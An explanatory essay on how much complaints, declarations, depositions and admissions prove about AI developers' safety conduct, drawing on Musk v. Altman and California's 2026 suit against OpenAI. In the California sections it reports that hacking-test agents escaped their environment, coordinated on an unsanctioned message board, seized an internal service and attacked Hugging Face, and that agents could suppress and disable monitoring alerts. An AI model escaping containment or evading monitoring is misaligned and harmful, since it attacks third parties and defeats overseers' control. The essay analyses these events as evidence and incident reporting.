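# How much complaints, sworn declarations, depositions, exhibits and amicus briefs prove about AI companies' safety conduct

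## How a lawsuit turns claims into evidence

AI developers do most of their safety work in private. Staff at companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic test a model before release, argue about the results and decide what to fix, and outsiders mostly learn only what the company publishes. A lawsuit is one of the few ways to learn more, because courts can order a company to hand over emails and test records, and its executives and former employees to answer questions under oath. Some of that material becomes public, which has made court papers a main source on developers' safety conduct, meaning what they did, rather than what they promised, about testing, review, safeguards and disclosure.

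The term "court papers" covers both an accusation that a lawyer drafted last week and an email that an engineer wrote years before anyone thought of suing. How much a document proves depends a good deal on the stage of the case it comes from and on how the other side could challenge it.

*Musk v. Altman* is a useful example. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or around $45 million, according to Fortune (2025). In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft. He filed first in a California state court and then in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a federal court whose case list gives August 5, 2024 as the filing date. By the eve of trial, Fortune (2026) reported, two claims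 remained. One was breach of charitable trust, which alleged that Musk's donations came with a binding commitment to run OpenAI as a nonprofit. The other was unjust enrichment, which alleged that the defendants had profited from something they had no right to keep. All the defendants denied wrongdoing. The trial took three weeks in Oakland in April and May 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, and ended with a finding that Musk had sued too late.

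Neither claim was about whether OpenAI tested its models properly. Safety came up indirectly, because Musk argued that money had displaced a safety mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central fight as whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. The lawyers were gathering material for an argument about a charity, which matters when quoting the trial on safety.

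### From complaint to verdict

A US civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes an injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's outline of the process. Each statement of fact in a complaint is an allegation that the plaintiff still has to prove. Lawyers file federal court papers electronically, and U.S. Courts explains that the papers appear immediately on PACER, the courts' online document service. The public can therefore read a complaint almost at once, and the first filing to make the news is usually the least tested one in the case.

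The defendant normally has 21 days to file an answer, which admits or denies the allegations, as the American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial* explains. Denials are routine, so they are weak evidence. Admissions are more useful because the plaintiff no longer has to prove those points. Before answering, a defendant may file a motion to dismiss. A U.S. Courts guide for journalists lists the typical grounds: the court lacks authority over the case, the plaintiff delivered the papers improperly, the law recognizes no such claim, or the plaintiff has shown no injury of its own. The list does not include factual error by the plaintiff, so a judge can deny the motion without considering whether the events happened. The answer and the motion are also public unless the judge seals them.

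The next stage is discovery, which takes place before trial. Each side can require the other to hand over emails, texts and files and to answer written questions under oath. It can also take depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath while a court reporter records every word. Witnesses who aren't parties to the case may also have to produce documents or answer questions under oath, as the National Women's Law Center notes. Lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* were able to question Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had left OpenAI's board in 2023, in this way.

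Very little of this material is public at first. Under the federal rules, lawyers must not file depositions or document requests until they use them in the case. Under a local rule in *Filing of Discovery Documents*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, they may then file only the excerpts that bear directly on the matter. Reporters have no right to attend a deposition. A judge can also issue a protective order forbidding the parties to disclose what they received, and the transcripts often stay with the lawyers. A witness's words generally become public before trial only when one side attaches a few pages of the transcript to a motion.

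Many of those attachments arrive at summary judgment, when either side can ask the judge to decide all or part of the case without a trial, arguing that no factual dispute requires one and that the law clearly favors that side. To show what evidence exists, the parties file internal documents, deposition excerpts and declarations (written statements signed under penalty of perjury). OpenAI and Microsoft asked for summary judgment and were mostly denied, as Swift (2026) reported in January in *OpenAI bid to block trial on Musk's fraud claims denied*. The denial meant that some facts were still in dispute, not that the judge believed Musk.

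Most cases go no further than this stage, and many end well before it. The vast majority of federal civil suits end without a trial, through a judge's order or a settlement, and a settlement can keep its terms and the discovery material confidential. Documents about a company's safety conduct may therefore stay in a law firm's files and never become public.

At trial, the default changes to public access. The Federal Judicial Center's guide for judges, *Confidential Discovery* (2012), describes a strong presumption that the public can see evidence the court admits. In the Musk case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. From May 4 the public could also listen live, according to the court's notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), though the court prohibited recording.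 Lawyers could show jurors an exhibit only if the judge had admitted it, both sides had agreed to it, or the judge had given express permission.

The Ninth Circuit's *Preliminary Instructions*, model wording from the federal appeals court that covers California, lists what jurors may rely on: sworn testimony, admitted exhibits, facts on which the lawyers agree and facts that the judge tells jurors to accept. The complaint is not on the list. Opening statements and closing arguments are not evidence either, though newspapers often quote them. In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to prove a claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means persuading the jury that it is more probably true than not. A finding is the conclusion of fact that a judge or jury then reaches. Musk's nine jurors were only advisory, so their verdict took effect because the judge adopted it.

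### What a court lets in and what deserves belief

The word "evidence" combines two judgments, admissibility and weight. The judge decides admissibility, which is whether a court may consider an item at all. Weight is how far the item should move a reasonable person's belief in a claim, and jurors decide that for themselves. A likelihood ratio expresses weight as a number by comparing how probable the item is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

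Much of the argument over admissibility is about how a speaker knows something. Personal knowledge is what a witness saw, heard or did, not what others told them. Someone who watched a van back into a garden wall has personal knowledge of the accident, but a neighbor who came home later and was told about it does not. A lawyer can object to a question that asks the neighbor to describe the crash.

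Hearsay is a statement made outside the current proceeding and offered to prove that what it says is true. Suppose the neighbor testifies, "Tom told me the driver was on the phone." This is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that the driver was on the phone. The claim then depends on what Tom saw, and nobody can ask him how much of the cab was visible from the pavement. The same sentence is not hearsay if the lawyer only wants to show that Tom had heard about the accident by dinnertime.

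The hearsay rule has many exclusions and exceptions, which the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* reproduces, and two of them matter a lot for AI companies. An employee's statement about a matter within the scope of the job, made while still employed, is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against the company. Courts can also admit records that a business keeps as a regular practice, if someone with knowledge made them or supplied the information at about the time of the events and nothing suggests that the records are untrustworthy. Together these provisions let in a good deal of internal email and could let in test logs.

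A third provision, the rule on inconsistent statements, has just become broader. Until December 2026, jurors could treat a witness's contradictory earlier statement as true only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, in a deposition or another proceeding. The Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment that removed this condition on December 1. The reason, according to a draft committee note in a document from the American Association for Justice (2024), is that the witness is now in court, under oath, and lawyers can ask about the earlier statement there. If a former safety researcher testifies that a review went well after writing in a blog post that it did not, jurors can now take the post as evidence about the review itself. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial under the old wording.

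Courts can exclude useful evidence and admit weak evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) excluded some useful material. Musk wanted to use social media posts from May 17, 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave reasons for leaving, and the judge excluded them as hearsay. Musk's lawyers replied that they did not need the posts to be true, only to help show that Musk had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn any sooner. The judge rejected that argument because Musk had already hired lawyers to look into it in 2023. The ruling did not depend on whether the posts were accurate, and they are still worth reading for anyone who wants to know why the executive left, with the usual caution about people explaining their own departures. Musk could probably have used the same words if the executive had written them to a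 colleague while still employed, about matters within the job.

The exclusions also hurt OpenAI. Its witnesses could not tell jurors that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had decided not to object to the company's restructuring, partly because nobody from either office would testify and face cross-examination (questioning by the side that did not call the witness). They also could not cite the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's 2023 dismissal. The court treated two press articles differently. It excluded a *Wall Street Journal* report on the dismissal, even where McCauley had quoted it in a deposition, but allowed questions to Toner about an *Economist* article because Toner and McCauley had written it.

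Courts admit false or mistaken material just as easily. Musk testified that the defendants had stolen a charity, while AP reports the defense position that nobody had ever promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. The jury heard sworn testimony for both accounts, which cannot both be right. Swift (2026), in *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call*, thought that the testimony about when Musk should have sued left jurors with two seemingly improbable assertions. The judge said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026). Judges also admit some exhibits only for a limited purpose. For example, a judge might admit an email to show that an executive received a warning about a model, but tell jurors not to treat it as proof that the warning was correct.

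### Four questions for any court paper

A reader outside the courtroom can ignore the rules of admissibility but has to do the weighing alone. Jurors get some help with it. The Ninth Circuit's *Credibility of Witnesses* tells them that they may believe all of a witness's testimony, part of it or none, and suggests what to look at: the witness's chance to see or know the thing, memory, manner, interest in the outcome, bias, and how the testimony fits with the other evidence. It also warns them that the number of witnesses on a point does not settle it. Manner is invisible on paper, and many court papers never reach a jury, so for the outside reader the list needs some adapting. Four questions cover most of it:

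1. Who is speaking, and how do they know?
2. What would a falsehood cost them?
3. Who has had the chance to test it?
4. Who chose what we are shown?

The claims in a court filing often come from someone other than the person named on its front page. A lawyer writes the complaint, and a witness may be repeating what a colleague said. The usual problem in AI cases is that a witness, such as a board member, has firsthand knowledge of a meeting about a model's safety review but not of the review itself.

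The risk of lying under oath has to be weighed against what a witness could gain by it. A sworn lie risks prosecution for perjury, but that threat is strongest for statements that someone could later disprove, and much weaker for "I don't recall". Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and the judge held that this bore directly on his credibility and possible financial incentives. Brockman told the same jury that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

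A claim has been tested when someone with a motive to find errors in it has had a chance to look for them. A trial offers a better chance than any earlier stage, but time is limited. Musk and the OpenAI defendants each had 24 hours to present their case on liability, including opening and closing arguments, so the lawyers had to choose which statements to challenge.

Nothing on the jurors' list corresponds to the last question, which is also the one outsiders neglect most. Every document in the public file is there because somebody wanted it there, usually to win a point about something other than safety. Before trial, a document may be one side's excerpt from a long transcript. At trial, both sides choose the evidence and a judge excludes some of it, which is better, but the sides still choose for relevance to the claims. In *Musk v. Altman*, the parties had little reason to introduce an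 ordinary safety review that bore on neither the charity nor the money, so the absence of such a review from the exhibits is not evidence that none took place.

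## Allegations in complaints

A lawyer who usually saw none of the events writes the complaint. The lawyer draws on the client's account, public documents and sometimes an investigator's interviews, and organizes the material around what the plaintiff must legally prove. Nobody swears to an ordinary civil complaint. The lawyer only signs it, which is a weaker assurance of accuracy than most readers assume.

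### What the signature promises

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11(b)(3), a lawyer who signs or files a complaint or other court paper certifies that each factual claim has evidence behind it or, if the paper specifically says so, "will likely have evidentiary support" after more investigation or discovery. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances. A plaintiff can therefore sue on a reasoned suspicion, as long as the complaint labels it as one. Otherwise the rule would be unfair, because people harmed by a company can rarely get its records without suing first. California's courts have a near copy of the rule in section 128.7 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure.

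When the expected evidence never turns up, the lawyer must stop pressing the allegation but need not amend the complaint to remove it, as the committee that drafted the rule's current wording explained in its 1993 notes. An allegation that its author has abandoned can therefore stay in the public file permanently, unchanged.

Plaintiffs usually mark a suspicion with the phrase "on information and belief", which means that they have heard, read or inferred something and do not claim to know it firsthand. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted such allegations where the defendant alone holds the facts, or where other known facts make the inference plausible. Only the company holds the facts about whether it disregarded its own test results, so the phrase is normal in complaints about AI safety and is not a sign of bad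 faith.

A judge can punish a lawyer who breaks Rule 11, but an opponent who wants a sanction must first serve the request on the lawyer and wait 21 days. A lawyer who withdraws or corrects the claim in that time avoids the sanction. The penalty can be no larger than deterrence requires. In *Goldman v. Barrett*, a defamation case, the Second Circuit upheld a sanction of $10,000, which would be a small fraction of the legal fees in a suit against a large AI company. Courts in that circuit sanction a factual allegation only when it utterly lacks support, so even weak support is usually enough to avoid a penalty. Lawyers probably worry more about losing the trust of a judge they will appear before again than about sanctions.

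Plaintiffs have little reason to fear a defamation suit over what they allege in a complaint. Section 47(b) of California's Civil Code gives statements in a lawsuit an absolute privilege if they have some connection to the case, so that people can bring disputes to court without fear of a second suit. The state's supreme court confirmed in *Silberg v. Anderson* (1990) that malice does not remove the privilege. But in *Rothman v. Jackson* (1996), a California appeals court refused to extend it to accusations that Michael Jackson's side had made at a press conference. A private plaintiff who repeats an allegation to reporters therefore risks a defamation suit.

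Some complaints are verified, meaning the plaintiff signs them under penalty of perjury. The Ninth Circuit treats a verified complaint as a declaration at summary judgment, to the extent that the signer has personal knowledge of the facts. Verification adds much less when the signer swears only that they believe what others reported.

Judges don't check the facts early on either. In federal court, the first serious test is plausibility, which the Supreme Court set out in two cases. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had secretly agreed not to compete. The companies had stayed out of one another's territories, but each might have done so for its own reasons. That behavior was about as probable without a conspiracy as with one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and the Court held that the complaint needed more. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*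 (2009), a man whom the government had detained after the September 11 attacks alleged that the attorney general knew of and condoned harsh treatment of detainees because of their religion and origin. The Court refused to assume that this was true because it was a bare conclusion.

A federal judge sets aside the complaint's legal conclusions, assumes that the remaining facts are true and asks whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant broke the law. The Supreme Court said in *Iqbal* that the inference need not be probable. California's state courts use an older procedure, the demurrer, in which the judge also assumes the facts and ignores the conclusions. A judge who lets a complaint proceed under either test has decided only that its allegations would support a legal claim if they were proved.

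### California's complaint against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

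In the first paragraph of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges every fact that follows on information and belief. These include what OpenAI told the attorney general's own staff, which the office presumably knows directly, and that OpenAI has a culture of putting growth ahead of safety, which is an inference. Because the label is the same for both, readers have to work out which allegations rest on direct knowledge and which are inferences.

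The easiest allegations to check are quotations from documents that OpenAI or its staff have published. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two: a report by OpenAI in October that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The lawyers choose each passage and what surrounds it, so the selection may mislead. They also quote current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" that fast progress leads to a catastrophic loss of control, but that is a forecast about AI in general and does not bear on whether OpenAI ran its tests carefully last summer.

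Some allegations describe what OpenAI told investigators. The one that made headlines is that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Outsiders cannot see the letter or the meeting notes. But OpenAI knows what it told the state and could easily discredit a lawyer who misreported it to the judge. In the statements that Boone and Smalley quote, OpenAI's spokesperson does not dispute the number. It seems safe to believe that OpenAI gave the state a figure of this size.

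It is much less clear what the figure counts. The complaint uses "lost control" without quotation marks, so the phrase may be the state's own wording. It could cover anything from an agent opening a blocked web page to a break-in at another company. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", which suggests that an attack by hundreds of agents counts as one incident. The figure also includes only known incidents, and a company that monitors more closely will find more of them. Without the number of test runs, readers cannot calculate a rate.

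Allegations about internal practice are harder to check. The state alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections during experiments, and that it failed to follow its own policies. To check the second allegation, a reader would need the policy, the test logs and probably someone who was there. Discovery may produce all three. Until then, the public can check such an allegation only where OpenAI has publicly described the same practice.

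The complaint's central accusation is that OpenAI acted "knowingly", that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that the cause was a culture of rapid development. These claims about knowledge and motive deserve the least weight of any in the document. A suit that accuses a company of misleading and endangering the public is much stronger if the company knew of the danger, so lawyers will allege knowledge in almost every such case, whether or not they have an email that shows it. The allegation is therefore very weak evidence that the company knew, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. "Foreseeable" is also partly a judgment about what a reasonable company would have expected.

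OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. None of this denies that the attack happened. The point about other labs has some support, because other developers face a private suit over similar events, but OpenAI could still have handled a common problem badly. The two sides contradict each other on cooperation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A judge could settle that dispute by looking at what OpenAI handed over. Like the complaint, the press statement is unsworn, and OpenAI has as much reason to present itself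 well as the state has to accuse it.

### Checking the allegations against two reports

OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each published a long account of the Hugging Face incident on August 26, 2026, almost three months before the suit. OpenAI's is a technical report. METR's, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was written by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Together, the two accounts cover a good part of what the state alleges.

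| Allegation by the state | What the two reports contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents took part in the attack | METR counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, of which about 700 joined the attack | Corroborated |
| The attack lasted about two and a half days | OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13 | Corroborated |
| OpenAI removes safeguards when it tests models | OpenAI confirms this and explains that it wanted to measure the models' full abilities | Corroborated, though the state leaves out the reason |
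| OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI lists signals in late May, on June 27 and on July 5 | "Missed" corroborated, "ignored" disputed |
| By OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face | OpenAI dates its own detection to July 19 and its notice to Hugging Face to July 20 | Disputed |
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | Both reports concern one incident and the events around it | Nobody outside can check it |
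| OpenAI's culture puts growth before safety | METR did not examine this | Nobody outside can check it |

The corroborated rows are weaker evidence than they look. The simplest explanation for the match is that the state's lawyers used both reports, which they had almost three months to read before filing. A reader who already knows METR's count learns nothing more about the number of agents from the complaint's "hundreds".

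The warning signs are the strongest part of the state's case. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission around May 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, another alert led responders to an internal software service that agents had taken over with administrator-level access. That time OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and told the vendor. It resumed hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the public internet again.

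The state's lawyers wrote that OpenAI "ignored or missed" early signals, which is true if it did either. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several of them, so "missed" is nearly undisputed. "Ignored" suggests that someone understood the danger and carried on, which OpenAI's account of July 5 and 6 contradicts, at least for the last signal. Complaints often join a stronger and a weaker claim with "or", and it is always safer to assume only the weaker one.

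The same history bears on what OpenAI knew. The state accuses it of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment that was flawed and exploitable. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that the models might be dangerous, since it was running the tests to find out how well they could hack. What it knew about the environment is harder to establish. By July 6, OpenAI knew that agents had broken into one of its internal services. It closed the holes it had found, but by OpenAI's account the agents then used a separate one that nobody had known about. A defender will say that no one can patch an unknown flaw. The state can answer that agents had just taken over the service that was supposed to help contain them, so it would have been prudent to wait longer than a day or two. OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand at the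 time what the message board and the messages between agents meant. If so, the company had information that the people who could have acted on it lacked. Only internal messages and sworn testimony could show whether OpenAI's report is accurate.

The complaint and the technical report differ on who told whom, even though the state attributes its version to OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI "claims" to have become aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in on July 16. According to the technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on July 19, contacted Hugging Face, concluded on July 20 that the two events were probably connected and told Hugging Face so. OpenAI may have given another version elsewhere, but the complaint's paragraph cites no source. The discrepancy matters little, because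 in both versions the agents attacked another company for days and OpenAI found out nearly a week later, which is the monitoring gap the state wanted to point out.

METR cannot settle this dispute, because its assignment did not cover OpenAI's process for investigating the incident. The assignment also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, supplied the data, and had the right to redact non-public information. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of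 OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

This list of limits is unusually frank, and how much the limits matter depends on the claim. They hardly matter for the number of attacking agents. OpenAI had no reason to supply data that made the attack look bigger, so "about 700" is probably accurate to within counting error. METR's report doesn't support claims that would flatter OpenAI, such as that its staff responded sensibly, because nobody asked METR to look into them.

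### Whether a state plaintiff deserves more belief

Readers often give a state's complaint more weight than a private plaintiff's, and there is a decent argument for doing so. An attorney general can issue investigative subpoenas and read the responses before deciding whether to sue, while a private plaintiff has to sue before getting documents. The attorney general's office also appears in the same courts year after year and has a reputation to protect. Its allegations should therefore rest on more evidence, on average.

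California's case follows that sequence. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued about seven weeks later. But how much extra credit the complaint deserves depends on what the subpoena produced, and by the state's own account it produced very little. If OpenAI handed over mostly blog posts and redacted messages, the state's lawyers wrote most of the complaint from public material. The complaint's opening paragraphs contain one important fact that a private plaintiff could not have had, the figure of 80.

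A private suit filed four days before Bonta's is a good comparison. On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies in the same court and under the same unfair competition law. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was until recently New Jersey's attorney general, so the skill of the lawyers is no reason to prefer the state's complaint. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites *The New York Times*, the BBC and ABC News in footnotes for its examples of misbehaving agents. The examples have no more authority than the news reports, but a reader can check each footnote, while the state's opening paragraphs have no footnotes. The private lawyers were also more careful on the one point where the two complaints overlap and OpenAI disputes the state. They alleged only that OpenAI did not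 discover the attack until days after it happened, which fits OpenAI's own dates.

Florida's suit of June 1, 2026 draws on yet another kind of source. It concerns ChatGPT's effect on its users, including children, and names Sam Altman personally along with five OpenAI companies. It runs to more than 80 pages and makes ten claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) reads in full "Not so", and the first footnote cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls, which the lawyers last opened on the day they filed. The complaint sets the company's public promise beside a denial. Anyone can confirm the promise, and the access date is useful because companies edit their pages. The denial needs separate proof, some of which outsiders can gather.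 A researcher can open a teenager's account and check whether the controls work, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the July hacking tests.

Florida also makes the kind of claim that is harder to check. According to the case summary in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Outside experts usually publish their warnings, so a reader can find them, but checking the internal warnings has to wait for documents.

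Attorneys general in both states are also elected politicians, and suing a famous AI company gets attention. The press release for California's suit is titled *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). This doesn't make the allegations false, but it offsets some of the credibility that a public office might otherwise lend them. It seems better to give extra weight only to the particular allegations that rest on what a state learned through its legal powers, and to treat the rest like a private plaintiff's.

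### When the witnesses take it back

Complaints about a company's inner workings often rely on unnamed former employees. This practice has the longest history in securities suits. A 1995 federal law requires shareholders who claim fraud to state facts that point strongly to intent, and it generally delays discovery until the judge rules on a motion to dismiss. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore hire investigators to interview former staff and quote them under labels such as "Confidential Witness 1". In two well-known cases, the defendant later got to question the unnamed witnesses.

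In one case, shareholders alleged that Boeing had hidden failed stress tests on the 787. They cited a confidential source whom they described as a Boeing engineer with direct access to the test results, and a judge let the case go ahead because of that source. When Boeing's lawyers deposed the man, he denied most of what the complaint attributed to him. He had worked for a contractor, not Boeing, and had no firsthand knowledge of the tests. The shareholders' lawyers had relied on their investigator and had never spoken to him before they filed. The judge dismissed the case. In 2013 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the dismissal and told the lower court to consider sanctions, which that court imposed on the lawyers in 2014.

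In the Lockheed Martin case, several confidential witnesses also disowned statements in the complaint, and Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan had witnesses and the investigator testify. He concluded in 2013 that the investigator had led some witnesses to present guesses as facts, but he also thought that some had then felt pressure to deny things they really had said. He let the case continue, and Lockheed settled it for $19.5 million.

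These cases became famous because they went wrong, so they don't indicate how often confidential witnesses recant. They do show how it happens. A complaint can present a witness's guess as fact or inflate the witness's job title. A witness who still needs work in the same industry may also retract a true statement when facing the former employer's lawyers, which is a real possibility in a field as small as frontier AI. A recantation should therefore lower a reader's confidence in the allegation but not eliminate it. In both cases, the problem surfaced only because someone questioned the witnesses. If either company had settled early, the allegations would still be in the file, and later writers would probably be quoting them.

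In an AI case, the useful details about an unnamed source are the person's job, when they held it and how they know what they claim. An account from an engineer who ran the test in question and describes the result deserves much more weight than one from "a former employee" who heard that the safety team was unhappy.

### What an admission is worth

A complaint's numbered paragraphs become more useful once the defendant responds to them in its answer. The defendant can admit an allegation, deny it, or plead lack of knowledge, which counts as a denial. An admission settles the fact for that lawsuit unless the judge lets the defendant change its answer. In federal court, a defendant also admits most allegations that it fails to deny, and California has a similar rule.

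An admission is stronger evidence than an allegation because of who makes it. A plaintiff gains by making an accusation whether or not it is true, while a defendant loses by admitting a lapse and will seldom do so unless it happened and is easy to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers would allege a certain lapse in 90 percent of cases where it happened and in 60 percent of those where it did not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an allegation should move a reader who thought the lapse 50 percent likely to 60 percent. Now suppose that a company would admit the lapse in 20 percent of cases where it happened and in 0.2 percent of those where it did not. The ratio is 100, so an admission should move the same reader to about 99 percent. A denial should change the reader's estimate little, because 80 percent of guilty companies would deny the lapse, as would nearly all innocent ones.

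Admissions tend to be narrow, however. In a typical answer, the company admits that it published a certain report, refers the court to the report for its contents and denies everything else in that paragraph of the complaint. A reader has to compare the complaint with the answer to see which words the defendant accepted. If OpenAI admitted only that it had "communicated with" the attorney general's office about incidents in testing, the number 80 would still be an allegation.

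OpenAI's answer to California's complaint was not yet due in early December, because defendants in the state's courts have 30 days to respond after the complaint is delivered. The answer may be stronger evidence than most, because someone at OpenAI will have to sign it under penalty of perjury unless an honest admission could lead to a criminal prosecution. California normally requires this of defendants when the state sues. Nobody swore to the complaint itself, because the state is not required to verify its own complaints.

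Until then, the technical report is the closest thing to an admission. California can use it against OpenAI because the state's hearsay rule has an exception for a party's own statements when an opponent offers them. OpenAI also had little to gain from publishing that its staff had seen agents on the internet in May. But OpenAI wrote the report for the public, chose what to include and can still explain or correct it at trial.

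## Sworn declarations

A declaration is usually the first document in a lawsuit in which someone who saw the events describes them under their own name. The witness signs it under penalty of perjury, which adds weight, but probably less than most readers assume or news reports often imply. The signature adds far more weight to some sentences than to others.

### From interview to signature

Witnesses once had to swear to a written statement in front of a notary or another official. In 1976 Congress removed that step for most federal purposes. Under Title 28, section 1746 of the U.S. Code, a written statement has the same legal force as a sworn one if the witness signs and dates it and declares it true under penalty of perjury. The usual wording, reproduced in FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 1746*, declares that "the foregoing is true and correct". Lawyers and reporters call these declarations sworn,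 although they are technically unsworn because nobody administers an oath. Prosecutors can still charge a lie in one as perjury, according to the Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. The maximum federal sentence is five years in prison. California's state courts accept similar declarations.

A lawyer typically interviews the witness, drafts the declaration in numbered paragraphs around what the motion needs, and sends it to the witness for corrections. This is proper, since most witnesses don't know which facts matter legally. But the declaration then covers only what a friendly lawyer chose to ask about, and no opposing lawyer is there to ask about the rest. An engineer whose team ran twelve safety tests, two of which went badly, can truthfully declare that the team ran twelve tests before release and leave out the results.

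Under Rule 56(c)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a declaration used at summary judgment must be based on personal knowledge, state facts that would be admissible at trial and show that the witness is competent to testify about them. Most declarations open with a stock sentence claiming personal knowledge, which proves very little. The later paragraphs, where the witness describes their job and what they did in it, are much more useful. A former employee who writes "I attended the launch review and heard the team lead ask for another week" is stating a fact, while "leadership ignored the review" is a conclusion that a judge can disregard.

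Judges can also disregard a declaration that contradicts the witness's own deposition. The Second Circuit reasoned in *Perma Research v. Singer* (1969) that summary judgment would be nearly useless if a party could create a factual dispute by signing a statement that contradicted their own damaging testimony. The Ninth Circuit applies the rule only when the contradiction is clear and the judge finds that it is a sham, so a witness can still correct an honest mistake. In *Yeager v. Bowlin* (2012), the test pilot Chuck Yeager said more than a hundred times in his deposition that he did not recall something, then signed a declaration that described the events in detail. The trial judge refused to consider the declaration, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Outside readers should be just as wary when a witness remembers more in a declaration than in an earlier deposition.

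### What the threat of perjury adds

The argument for trusting sworn statements more than unsworn ones has three steps, each partly right: the law punishes people who lie under oath, people fear punishment, and so people who swear to something are more likely to be telling the truth.

Perjury is a narrower crime than it seems. A prosecutor has to prove that the witness said something false, that it mattered to the case and that the witness knew it was false. That rules out honest mistakes, almost all opinions, and misleading statements that are literally true. The Supreme Court settled the last point in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A lawyer had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied that his company had once had one. This was true, but he had also had one himself. The Court threw out his perjury conviction because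 the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. A declaration offers no chance for a follow-up, and a carefully drafted one can leave a false impression without containing a false sentence.

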